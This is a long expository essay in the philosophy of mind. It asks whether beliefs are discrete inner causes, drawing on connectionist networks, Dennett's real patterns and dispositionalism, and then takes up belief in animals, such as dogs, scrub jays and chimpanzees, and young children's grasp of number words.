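The girl in the earlier example fetches her towel because she believes that tomorrow is Tuesday. Most people would say that she wouldn't have fetched it if she hadn't believed this. But they might disagree about whether this can be true only if some item inside her is the belief.

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, applies Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation to this disagreement. One event depends on another if it wouldn't have happened without the other. One event produces another if it helps to bring it about, as a kick produces the movement of a ball. If a gardener goes on holiday and her tomatoes die, their death depends on her failure to water them, but her failure didn't produce it. Curry says the claim that behaviour depends on beliefs is uncontroversial, at least among people who think beliefs exist. The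 controversial claim is that a belief is a "cog" in the mechanism that produces behaviour.

Philosophers usually credit this claim to Davidson, but Curry shows that Davidson's view was subtler. Davidson thought that beliefs are dispositions, and that the producing cause of an action is an event closely associated with the belief, such as noticing or remembering something. On this view, suddenly remembering her belief about Tuesday at bedtime causes the girl to go upstairs, rather than the belief itself, which she has even when she is asleep.

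A desire can produce an action even when the action doesn't depend on it. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives an example. Alice wants to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. Either desire could take her there. Suppose the desire to see her assistant was the one that did. If she had lacked it, the other might have taken over and she would have gone anyway, so her trip didn't depend on the desire that produced it. Anyone who wants to explain behaviour by dependence alone needs another way to say why Alice went.

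### Can beliefs come and go one at a time?

Ramsey and colleagues use Alice, among other examples, to show what common sense assumes about beliefs. Their term for this is propositional modularity, the assumption that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and play a causal role in producing other beliefs and behaviour. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau might know that the butler's hotel is closed for the season and that the butler's train no longer runs. Either fact is enough to show that the butler is lying, but according to common sense, Clouseau may have used just one of them.

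To show how a mind might violate this assumption, Ramsey and colleagues built two small neural networks. Each had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Units pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, or weights, and training adjusts these weights. (It also adjusts a "bias", a number added to the total that a unit receives.)

They trained the first network, Network A, on sixteen sentences. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills" and "Fish have fleas". They coded the subject of each sentence as eight ones and zeros and the rest as another eight. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two new sentences, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales"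 as false.

Network B had the same training, plus one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed throughout, so the researchers could not find the new sentence by looking for an addition, as they could have if the networks had stored sentences separately. Each weight helped to store information about many sentences, and information about each sentence was spread over many weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer. They also could not find any feature of the weights and units common to all the possible networks that store this information.

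Ramsey and colleagues concluded only that if human memory works like these networks, and if the networks model thought itself and not just the brain hardware that carries it out, then beliefs do not exist. They did not claim that human memory does work this way, and they described their networks as tiny toys.

Some critics suggest that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that sentence, which in Network A is the four numbers 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such a pattern is too brief to be a belief. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you rarely thought about it. Other critics identify the belief with the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so we can't say that one disposition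 was active when Clouseau reached his conclusion and another was not.

A third objection is that the network might store the sentences separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter parts of a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues admit that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument. Evidence about the states inside language models, which are vastly larger networks, now bears on how likely such a discovery is.

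Would Network A have accepted "Dogs have fur" if it had lacked that information? Another network trained without the sentence might still accept it, because it would have learned that cats have fur and that dogs are like cats in other ways. People's beliefs can be connected in a similar way. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, gives the example of the belief that 1567885 is odd, which he classes as tacit because the person has usually not yet inferred it. A person could hardly lack this belief without also failing to know that numbers ending in five are odd. So even in ordinary cases, removing one belief may mean removing others.

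It is also doubtful that Henry's nap shows that beliefs are separate items. *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* compares believing to owning. If Sarah owns twenty books, we can count the books, but it would be odd to ask whether she is in twenty separate states of owning, or whether she is in the same state of owning *War and Peace* today as yesterday. She can still sell one book and keep the rest. Likewise, Henry could stop believing one thing without losing an inner item that was his belief in it. But the comparison doesn't help with Alice and Clouseau, who provide the best argument for discrete beliefs in the paper these examples come from, because common sense seems to allow that one of their reasons had an effect while another didn't.

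### Patterns in noisy data

Dennett (1991) thinks beliefs can be real even if they don't correspond one by one to anything in the brain. *Real Patterns* illustrates this with pictures made of dots. A program printed each picture as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make a line of black and white squares. It also added different amounts of noise to the pictures, so the squares were easy to see in some and almost impossible to see in others.

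Suppose we want to send somebody one of these pictures. Sending every dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. If the noise has changed only 1% of the dots, we can send the rule "ten black, ten white" and a list of the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to say where each exception is, so the list takes 90 bits. With 10% noise, there are ninety exceptions and this simple list would take 900 bits again, but a better code can still save space. If each dot has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

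900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

| Noise | Dots the rule gets right | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 73 |
| 10% | 90% | 422 |
| 25% | 75% | 730 |
| 33% | 67% | 823 |
| 50% | 50% | 900 |

At 50% the rule predicts no better than a coin toss, and the pattern is gone. At 25% the pattern is still there, because someone who knows the rule can describe the picture more briefly and predict a hidden dot better than someone who doesn't. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in a similar way. If we know what a man believes and wants, and accept some mistakes, we can predict much of what he will do while ignoring nearly everything about his brain.

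As Dennett describes him, Fodor would ask how the pattern came about. He would think we learn something about reality from the pattern only if a hidden process contained it in a pure form, which noise then obscured. The program that printed the pictures worked this way, but we could get the same picture from a panel with 900 switches, one for each dot. To make the first square white, we could change a single instruction in the program, but we would have to change about a hundred switches on the panel. In both cases, the dots would have been different if the pattern had been different, so this dependence doesn't require a single inner item that carries the pattern.

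On the other hand, somebody must have set the switches, and they are very unlikely to have produced the squares by accident. Similarly, the replies of Block's machine fit a pattern of belief because of the thoughts of the programmers who wrote its list. Nobody wrote out our replies in advance, so when a person behaves consistently in thousands of new situations, there is good reason to think that her brain stores and reuses information. This falls well short of showing that her brain stores a separate item for each belief.

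### Program explanation

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) describes a regularity that is hard to find by looking inside a machine. Two boxes are connected by a wire. Whenever scientists press button *a* on the first box, a red light flashes on the second, and whenever they press button *b*, a green light flashes. Each box contains a computer, and each press sends a different string of ones and zeros along the wire. The scientists can work out step by step which light any string will turn on, but they can't see what all the "red" strings have in common. The strings are coded sentences. Button *a* sends sentences that are true according to the first computer's database, button *b* sends ones that are false according to it, and the second computer checks them against its own database.

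The boxes store information, so the story doesn't show that beliefs can exist without inner states. But a complete account of what happened on each occasion could leave out why the red light always went with button *a*.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a general account of such explanations in "Program Explanation" (1990). Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. One molecule strikes the glass and breaks a bond, but the water is so hot that another would have broken the glass if that one had missed. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking because it ensures that some molecule will break the glass, much as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits produce. On their view, the temperature is causally relevant even though it doesn't itself produce the crack.

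In the same way, the girl's belief that tomorrow is Tuesday might ensure that some brain state sends her to fetch the towel. That state could be different in another child, and it need not be a separate item that means "tomorrow is Tuesday". Without the belief, she would have had no such state and would have stayed downstairs. On this account, something inside her must produce the behaviour, but the belief doesn't have to be one of the things that produce it.

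This is a promising reply to the complaint that networks which store "Dogs have fur" have no weights in common. Flasks of boiling water have no arrangement of molecules in common either, but physicists can say what they share, namely the average energy of their molecules. If all we can say the networks share is that they accept "Dogs have fur", it is trivial to say that what they share ensures that they accept it. A defender of program explanation therefore needs to say more about what believers have in common.

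Alice's case is also a problem for program explanations. Given her beliefs, each of her two desires ensures that she will go to the office, so they seem to give equally good program explanations of her trip. But by hypothesis, she went because of only one of them.

### Beliefs as dispositions

Dispositionalists say that believers have in common only their dispositions to act, think and feel. Gilbert Ryle, who made this view popular in 1949, thought that a single belief can show itself "in a thousand different situations". Curry defends a version of the view with the example of a niece who confesses to her mother when she has done something wrong. Her confession makes sense because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. This explanation connects the confession with much else about her, such as telling her mother about everything important, feeling safe with her and expecting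 her to be forgiving.

If the niece hadn't believed that her mother loved her unconditionally, she wouldn't have confessed. For Curry, this is true because of the way the niece lives, whatever the mechanism behind it. Citing her belief is informative, though critics might object that it explains nothing, like saying that a glass broke because it tended to break. Even that explanation suggests that a normal glass would have survived. Similarly, citing the niece's belief rules out the possibility that she confessed because a sibling had threatened to tell on her.

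Dispositionalists can count more than outward behaviour towards having a belief. Eric Schwitzgebel includes feelings and silent thoughts, and he allows that a person may only partly fit the profile of a belief. If a man sincerely says that his job is safe but feels sick whenever his manager calls, there may be no simple answer to whether he believes it. If beliefs were stored sentences, the answer would depend on what is stored.

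A dispositionalist can also appeal to what Alice would have done in other circumstances. Suppose she would have stopped to think on her way to the office if she had heard that her assistant was ill, but would have walked on if she had heard that the email system was down. This suggests that she was going there to see him. A philosopher who thinks that desires are inner causes would reply that she would have stopped *because* the desire to see him was causing her trip. Davidson's own view allows a compromise in which her standing beliefs and desires could be dispositions, while the thought of her assistant that came to her over breakfast was an event that helped to produce the trip. This would explain the difference between her two reasons without requiring an inner item for every belief she has.

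Curry has a further reason to resist inner causes. Psychologists who study how people attribute beliefs often assume that ordinary people think of beliefs as producing behaviour, but he argues that they have no evidence for this. For example, young children can predict where somebody will look for a hidden toy, which shows that they can keep track of false beliefs, but not that they think of beliefs as parts of a mechanism. People may well talk about inner causes when asked for a theory of the mind, but they may not rely on this theory when they interpret each other. Ordinary talk doesn't settle whether people think of beliefs as causes either. If we say that Mary gave up smoking because she believes it is bad for her, we may mean only that she wouldn't have given it up otherwise.

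### True attributions without real beliefs

Krzysztof Posłajko thinks that ordinary people are committed to beliefs being inner causes, and that they are wrong. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he argues that beliefs exist but are not real. *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne devoted to the book, explains that he counts something as real only if it belongs to a natural kind. Copper is a natural kind, since tests on one piece tell us a lot about the next. We can truly call something a chair without supposing that chairs form a natural kind, and Posłajko thinks the same is true of beliefs. In his view, belief fails the strict test, which requires natural kinds to be reducible to fundamental physical properties, and also more liberal tests, which ask whether we can generalise from some members of the kind to others.

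Posłajko can accept that Mary wouldn't have given up smoking if she hadn't believed it was bad for her. He takes this to be a superficial fact about her dispositions to think, act and feel, which doesn't need a discrete item in her brain to make it true. Schwitzgebel's view is very close, except that he thinks the ordinary concept of belief is already superficial, whereas Posłajko wants to revise it.

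Several contributors to Studia Semiotyczne object. Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that belief could be a natural kind if its features occur together because of natural selection or because of how communities train their members to keep their commitments. Piotr Kozak argues that we can hold people to standards of rationality only if their beliefs are distinct from one another and cause what they do. Clouseau's case suggests why, since a critic who says that Clouseau reached the right conclusion for a bad reason assumes that there is a fact about which reason he used. Witold Hensel doubts that the debate should be about natural kinds. He argues that even kinds that depend on human conventions can pass the liberal tests for natural kinds, so passing them wouldn't show that beliefs are real in any interesting sense.

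Posłajko's comparison with chairs is helpful, but he seems too pessimistic about generalising. If we know that a stranger believes his train leaves in two minutes, we can predict quite a lot about him, and the same predictions will work for most others who believe this about their trains and want to catch them. If we can make such predictions about a class of people, it is hard to see why their membership of it should be any less real because their brains store the information differently.

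### Facts about minds and choices about a word

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Psychologists and neuroscientists could find out whether the brain stores information so that a person can lose one piece of it, or use it on one occasion and not on another. They might also find that Clouseau's conclusion sometimes comes from everything he knows about the butler at once, so that there is no answer to which fact he used. Experiments could also show whether ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes, which Curry denies and Posłajko accepts.

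But people could agree about all of this and still disagree about belief. Suppose that human memory turned out to work like Network A. Ramsey and colleagues would conclude that beliefs don't exist, just as chemists concluded that phlogiston doesn't. They quote William Lycan, who would say that we had been wrong about what beliefs are like, as astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues reply that, by such a liberal standard, we might as well say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Posłajko would still call belief reports true and deny only that they describe a natural kind. They would all expect the same behaviour from Henry and find the same things in his brain. Ramsey and colleagues say that deciding when a new theory has got rid of the old theory's entities is "bound to be a judgment call".

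Block tells us how his machine works, so the remaining question is whether to use the word "believes" for anything that behaves in the right way, or only for things that produce their behaviour in a certain way. The choice affects how much we learn from a belief report. A mother who says that her daughter believes tomorrow is Tuesday can expect the girl to act accordingly on either usage, but on the stricter one she is also saying something about how the girl's mind works.

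## Animals: belief without language

A dog can't tell us what he believes, so we have to work it out from what he does, if he believes anything. Norman Malcolm thought we often get this right. In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972) he described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this. He rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say he thinks the cat went up the oak.

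The example is persuasive because the dog is mistaken. There is no cat in the oak, so we can't explain his barking just by saying where the cat is. We seem to need a fact about where he takes the cat to be. But Davidson retold the story in "Rational Animals" (1982) to argue that the dog has no beliefs at all, a conclusion he had already defended in "Thought and Talk" (1975).

### Which tree does the dog have in mind?

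Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the one the cat climbed last time. Davidson asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as before. A person could believe one of these without the other, and we could find out by talking to her. It is hard to imagine what the dog could do to show us whether it believes either.

This rests on Davidson's view that what a belief is about depends on the believer's other beliefs. He thinks nobody can believe something about a tree without believing many other things, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. A creature need not hold any particular one of these beliefs, but if it held none of them, it would not be thinking about trees. He applied the same standard to people. The earth is one of several cool bodies circling a hot star, and if some of the ancients believed none of this,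 he wondered whether their belief that something was flat was really about the earth.

Davidson admitted that these considerations aren't a proof. He thought they show at most that when a creature doesn't speak, we lack the evidence for the fine distinctions we usually make between thoughts. Belief may not require such fine distinctions, because people's own beliefs are often indefinite. A customer who orders baked beans, for example, has no particular number in mind. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), adds that it would be a fallacy to argue that believers must speak because beliefs and sentences both have definite contents. Something other than speech might make a belief's content definite. If Fodor is right about the language of thought, an animal could have inner sentences without ever uttering one.

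The dog also has some network of expectations about trees. He presumably expects that they will stay where they are, and that cats can climb them but he can't. Davidson would say this is too little, but he doesn't explain why beliefs about burning should count for more than beliefs about climbing.

### Surprise

Davidson relied more heavily on an argument that Roskies reconstructs in three premises:

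1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.

It follows that only creatures with a language have propositional attitudes.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example of surprise. A man thinks he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. Davidson argues that to be surprised, the man has to notice that what he believed differs from how things are, so he needs the idea of a belief that can be true or false. The third premise depends on what Davidson calls triangulation. When two people talk about the same object, they can discover that they disagree, and he thinks this is how anyone gets the idea that the object is a certain way regardless of what either of them thinks.

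Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. If it means being able to pass psychologists' tests of whether children understand false beliefs, the second premise is implausible. Most researchers think that children fail these tests until about four, yet two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If it means only some grasp that the world may differ from what one thought, the third premise looks false, because creatures without language can be surprised. In an experiment by Karen Wynn (1992), five-month-old babies watched someone put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes they didn't expect. Roskies thinks that Davidson's argument seems convincing only because readers take the phrase in the weak sense in the second premise and in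 the strong sense in the third.

Davidson could say that looking for longer isn't surprise in his sense. A baby could compare an image of two toys with what she sees without thinking about her own beliefs. This is a fair point about the experiment, but his second premise is still doubtful. If creatures can form expectations and correct them without the concept of belief, it is less clear why believing should require that concept. Roskies also points out that a belief about a belief is itself a belief, so it would be odd if creatures needed beliefs about beliefs before they could have any beliefs at all.

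In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose a cup that might contain food, then offered them a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever the cup held. The animals were more likely to accept the offer if they hadn't been able to see where the food went. Changing the number of hiding places had the same effect. The result shows that chimpanzees can allow for error without language, but it doesn't prove that they have the concept of belief. A chimpanzee might accept the swap because it feels unsure, without thinking "my belief may be false".

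### An interpretationist who rejects the usual interpretation

People routinely predict much of what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them. On Dennett's view, this is enough to make dogs believers, and an ascriptivist who goes by our ordinary standards would agree. Davidson is also an interpretationist, but he denies that this is enough. He accepts that we may have no better way to explain what a dog does. But someone who knew nothing about engineering might have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile than to say that it wanted to destroy the aeroplane, and Davidson thinks they would be wrong.

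Davidson thinks that the best interpretation must find a rich pattern of reasons, and that only a speaker's behaviour contains one. Roskies finds this arbitrary, since Davidson would attribute beliefs to a person who kept quiet. Davidson could answer that the quiet person would say revealing things if she chose to speak. But dogs would also do revealing things in other circumstances, so he needs a reason to count only what a creature would say, which his argument about the concept of belief was meant to supply.

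Roskies thinks Davidson confuses having a belief with the evidence that someone has one. A rash can be good evidence of Lyme disease even though some patients never get one and many rashes have other causes. Likewise, speech may be the best evidence of belief without being the only evidence or part of what belief is. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, makes a similar point about concepts. He imagines a creature that stores a symbol for some kind of thing but has too little working memory to reason with it. He thinks that if a memory chip would let the creature reason with the symbol, the creature already has the concept without the chip.

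A constitutive interpretationist will not accept that this is a confusion, since the charge assumes that her view is wrong. The charge is more damaging to Davidson. He also held that mental events are physical events with causes and effects, so he ought to be open to the possibility that a dog's barking has the right sort of cause.

Rakoczy (2010), in *From Thought to Language to Thought*, says that common sense is the starting point for questions about animal minds but doesn't settle them. That seems right. Because we ordinarily credit dogs with beliefs, the burden of proof is on Davidson, and his arguments don't meet it. But we can't learn from this habit what is going on in the dog.

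### Fido's bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thought that dogs have states that work very much like beliefs. Fido watches his master bury a bone in the yard and later digs at the same spot. Seeing the bone buried produced a state in him that, together with his desire for the bone, sent him outside. If he had also expected an electric shock in the yard, he might have stayed indoors. Stich argued that a theory that explained all this without beliefs could probably explain human behaviour without them too, since dogs and people are related and behave alike in many ways.

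But he also thought it wasn't quite right to say that Fido believes there is a meaty bone in the yard. Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and plastic coated in suitably flavoured soya would fool him. We wouldn't say that a person this ignorant, who could never learn better, had the concept of a bone. Burge's patient was ignorant about arthritis, but his doctor could correct him, whereas nobody can explain to Fido that the plastic isn't a bone.

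David Armstrong had suggested an answer to this problem in 1973. When we say that the dog believes his master is at the door, we might be using our own words to pick out the man and the door, and claiming only that the dog has some way of thinking about each. We often describe people this way too. In one sense Oedipus wanted to marry his mother, although he did not think of her as his mother. Armstrong thought animal psychologists might eventually discover how the dog thinks of the man and the door.

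Stich first objects that English lets us exchange names in this way but not descriptions of what something is doing. Suppose Jones believes that the head of department is going to sit in on his class, and the only person who will actually sit in is also the only person who has seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow that Jones believes the head of department has seen this. Armstrong could reply by inventing a new verb that allowed us to exchange descriptions too, so Stich puts more weight on his second objection, that further research wouldn't help. Even if psychologists listed every shape, texture and molecule that makes Fido react to something as a bone, we still couldn't say he believes there is an object with those molecules in front of him, because he would have to know some chemistry to believe that.

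Stich concludes that we can say what a creature believes only if it shares a large part of our own network of beliefs. Davidson had instead required the beliefs in the network to be mostly true. Stich doesn't infer that Fido believes nothing. If a scientist of the distant future had a theory we couldn't begin to follow, it would be absurd to say that she had no beliefs about her subject because we couldn't state them. We ordinarily expect a belief to work in a certain way and to have a content we can express. Fido's state works that way, but we can't express its content, and Stich thinks our concept of belief doesn't settle whether such a state is a belief.

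He may have given up on content too soon. He says that if we can't state what a belief is, we have no obvious way to call it true or false. But Malcolm's dog is plainly wrong about the cat, and we can say that he would have been right if the animal he was chasing had been up the thing he is pawing. Starzak and Newen explain in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* why Davidson would object. Davidson held that a thought can be about a particular tree only if the thinker has some way of conceiving of it, which on his view takes a whole network of beliefs. Yet Oscar could think about water in 1750 because he had interacted with it, even though he knew nothing of its chemistry. The dog has also interacted with the tree, which he is leaning on.

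By our usual practice, the dog has the concept of an oak at least nominally. He may also have, psychologically, some concept that guides his chase and has no exact English equivalent.

### Maps in place of sentences

One reason no sentence fits the dog's thought may be that he doesn't think in anything like sentences. Thorpe (2021), in *Atomic Event Concepts in Perception, Action, and Belief*, models beliefs about where things are as links between a concept and a point on an inner map. When a bee finds flowers, it marks them at a point on its map. It can later use the mark to fly back or to perform the dance that shows other bees the direction and distance. Bees also take new shortcuts between places they know. Some researchers treat this as evidence of a map, but others think bees could do it without one. Chimpanzees in the dense Taï forest walk straight to a particular fruit tree from several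 directions.

Such a map can be wrong. An animal may mistake one thing for another, misjudge its own location, or put a mark in the wrong place for some other reason. Malcolm's dog has the cat marked at the oak when the cat is in the maple, and we can say this without supposing that the dog has a sentence in his head.

Thorpe also denies that a concept of an event must be built from concepts of the things involved. A baby might learn to recognise the event of Daddy changing her nappy without having any concept of a nappy. Similarly, a dog could recognise a cat's going up a tree without having a separate concept of a tree for Davidson to ask about. Our report of the dog's thought would then be inexact, because "He thinks the cat went up the oak" has parts that the thought lacks.

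It is harder to see how a map could represent that the cat is *not* in the oak, or that it is in the oak *or* the maple. Some philosophers who favour map-like formats accept that animals limited to them can't make logical inferences. But these animals might manage something close. When Jones and Call showed chimpanzees what was in the cup they hadn't chosen, they kept or changed their choice accordingly. This looks like reasoning from "it's in one or the other" and "it isn't in that one", but a chimpanzee could get the same result by faintly marking both cups on a mental map and then erasing one mark.

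### Food that the jays had hidden

Bennett argues in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that we attribute beliefs and desires to animals to explain what they do, and such an explanation has to compete with simpler ones. An ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries the body out of the nest, and we can predict this just from knowing that it has registered the smell. Starzak and Newen think that a belief can't be tied to a single response like this. A girl who thinks tomorrow is Tuesday, when she has swimming, may fetch her towel or hide it, depending on whether she likes swimming. They also hold that a state is more like a belief the more freely it combines with other information and different desires. If they are right, we can discover that an animal has beliefs by looking for this flexibility, before we know exactly what it believes.

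In Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), Albert Newen gives the example of an animal that knows there is food around and might use that information either to eat the food or to hide it. Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let jays bury peanuts and wax worms. The birds prefer the worms, but the worms rot. The jays buried one food, buried the other 120 hours later, and could search for both 4 hours after that, so the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food they buried first. Jays that had learned that old worms go bad searched first for the worms when the worms were fresh, and first for the peanuts when the worms were old.

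Clayton and Dickinson had removed all the food before the tests, which counts against the simplest rival explanation, that the jays could smell the worms. A second group of jays had always found fresh worms, because the experimenters had secretly replaced the old ones, and these jays still looked for worms first even after 124 hours. This makes it unlikely that jays forget where they put worms sooner than they forget where they put peanuts.

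The design is less effective at ruling out the possibility that the birds relied on how faint their memories were. A jay might have learned to avoid worms it only dimly remembered burying, without knowing how long ago it buried them. This would undermine the claim that jays remember *when* they buried something. Explaining their behaviour would still require an inner state, since the bird must have kept information about what it buried and where, and used it differently depending on what it had learned about worms.

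### Chimpanzees that change their minds

A belief should also respond to evidence. Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and their colleagues tested this at a sanctuary in Uganda in "Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs" (Science, 2025). A chimpanzee got a clue about which box held food and chose one, then got another clue and could choose again, according to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. 404 Media's *Chimps are capable of human-like rational thought, breakthrough study finds* gives a direct view of the food as an example of a strong clue and the sound of a shaken box as an example of a weak one.

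*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports results from two experiments of this design with 15 chimpanzees. In both, the animals switched boxes significantly more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, each with p < 0.001).

The design rules out the latest clue as the whole explanation for the chimpanzees' choices, because chimpanzees that just followed the latest clue would have switched equally often whichever clue came first. It doesn't rule out that they followed the more striking clue. An animal that finds the sight of food more exciting than a rattle will keep its first choice if it saw the food first and switch if it saw the food second, as if it were weighing evidence. The researchers say in their press release, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*,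 that their modelling excluded both explanations.

Another experiment in the abstract, with 22 chimpanzees, is better evidence against the second one. After an animal had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone or a leaf. Neither is food the animal wanted, but only the stone could have made the noise. In another version, the animal saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple on it. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch after seeing the stone or the picture, both of which undermined the first clue (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001). A preference for leaves over stones wouldn't explain why they reacted in the same way to the screens.

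A subtler possibility is that apes consider one clue at a time and forget the old one when a new one replaces it. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* describes behaviour that is hard to explain this way. When apes got new evidence that was as strong as the old but pointed elsewhere, they went back to check, and they looked first where they had originally thought the food was.

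The chimpanzees also took account of each other. In one experiment, a competitor chose the opposite box from the subject, who could see whether the competitor had evidence but not what it was. Subjects changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves did, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.043). This comes close to Davidson's triangle of two creatures and an object they disagree about, but without speech.

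Engelmann thinks it is very hard to explain the chimpanzees' behaviour without "some notion of reflection". A less demanding explanation is that a chimpanzee expects food more or less strongly in each box, as Ana was more or less confident of rain, and that the stone weakens one of these expectations. The chimpanzee would then not need to think about its reasons. But it would still have an inner state that is about where the food is, changes with the evidence and guides its choice. This explanation therefore gives hardly any reason to doubt that chimpanzees have beliefs, even if it is a reason to doubt that they think about them. The experiments also don't show what form the state takes. Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that he is agnostic about how apes could represent propositions without language, and that they may think mainly in pictures.

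We can't assume that dogs would do as well. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* describes an experiment by Blakey and colleagues in which one person always indicated the screen with the reward and another was right only half the time. When the two people later used a new signal, dogs and pigs trusted them equally. Two-year-old children did too, and many of them could have told the experimenters what they thought.

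## Young children: using a word before having its concept

A child who can talk gives us more evidence than a dog does, but her words can mislead us. Suppose a three-year-old called Mina points at some toy ducks one by one and says "one, two, three, four". Her father tells a visitor that she knows there are four ducks. Then he asks her to give him four, and she picks up seven and looks pleased. If he asked again, she might give him five or three.

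### Asking for four ducks

In 1990, Karen Wynn turned this situation into a test that psychologists now call Give-a-Number, or Give-N. *Acquisition of the Cardinal Principle Coincides with Improvement in Approximate Number System* describes a version in which a child first counts ten to fifteen toy fish, which shows whether she can say the words from "one" to "ten". The experimenter then asks her to put a certain number of fish in a bowl, checks with her ("Is that five?") and lets her change her answer. If she gets it right, the experimenter next asks for one more fish than before, and if she gets it wrong, for one fewer.

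In *Early number word learning*, children gave toy cars to a puppet. The study classed a child as a two-knower if she gave two cars correctly at least two times out of three but couldn't do the same with three cars. It classed a child who gave five cars correctly at least that often as a cardinal-principle knower, which roughly means she understands that the last word of a count gives the number of things.

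Requiring two correct answers out of three gives some protection against luck. If a child grabs at random and one handful in ten contains exactly four cars, the probability that she succeeds at least twice in three tries is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 0.03. If one handful in four contains four cars, the probability rises to about 0.16, so a single session may overestimate what some children know.

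Children usually learn the meanings of the number words in order. In many American samples, they can reliably give one thing when asked by about two and a half, take several months over each of "two" and "three", and grasp the cardinal principle at about three and a half or four. These ages vary a good deal. Few children seem to stay at "four" for long. Of the 38 children in one group in *Development of Preschoolers' Understanding of Zero*, seven were two-knowers, ten were three-knowers, only one was a four-knower, and the other 20 had mastered the principle.

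Psychologists disagree about what Mina understands when she can say "four" but can't give someone four things. Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel argued in 1978 that young children already understand the principles of counting and go wrong mainly when they try to apply them. Susan Carey thinks that "four" is at first only a word in a memorised list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, mo". On her view, children learn "one", "two" and "three" separately, by connecting each word with sets small enough to take in at a glance. They then notice that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before, and use this to work out what the later words mean.

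Carey's view better explains why children like Mina mostly don't count when somebody asks them for four ducks, since we would expect them to count if they knew what counting is for. But it may overestimate how much the children who pass Give-N understand. David Barner and colleagues (2012) told children how many things were in a box, added one more, and asked which of two numbers was now right, for example six or seven. Many children who had passed Give-N couldn't say. They may have learned a procedure for handing over five cars before they understood how the numbers are related.

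Give-N may also underestimate some children. *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* points out that the task tests whether children can produce a set, and that researchers know less about how this ability relates to recognising one. Mina might recognise four ducks when she sees them but still be bad at assembling a set of four.

### What each kind of possession predicts

If Mina has the concept of four only nominally, her father's report may follow our usual practice for reporting what people say, but we can predict little from it except that she will say the same sort of thing again, such as reciting the list when he points at ducks. We have no reason to expect her to notice when a duck goes missing, or to object if he calls five ducks "four".

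If she has the concept psychologically, the state that leads her to say "four" should also affect what she does in other situations. She should give him four ducks when he asks for them, take one back if she has given him five, and fetch four cups for four dolls. She might fail one of these tasks because she is tired or loses count. But if she fails all of them, it is hard to see what the state does besides lead her to say "four".

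Mina's nominal possession is also less secure than that of Burge's patient. We go on reporting his belief in the same words after we discover his mistake, but once Mina's father has seen the seven ducks, he is more likely to say that she doesn't know what "four" means yet and to take back his remark to the visitor. So we don't ordinarily treat reciting a word as enough. We allow for errors and gaps, but we also consider what the child can do, and an ascriptivist who relies on this practice has to accept what it implies about Mina.

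### A false belief or a different concept

A toddler called Theo sees some sheep in a field and says "dog". Linguists call this overextension, and it is common. Leslie Rescorla (1980) followed six children through much of their second year and found that they overextended about a third of their early words. Theo may think that the sheep are dogs. He may instead think that "dog" means any furry animal with four legs, in which case he is wrong only about the word. Or he may know that they aren't dogs but have no word for sheep, so he uses the nearest one he has.

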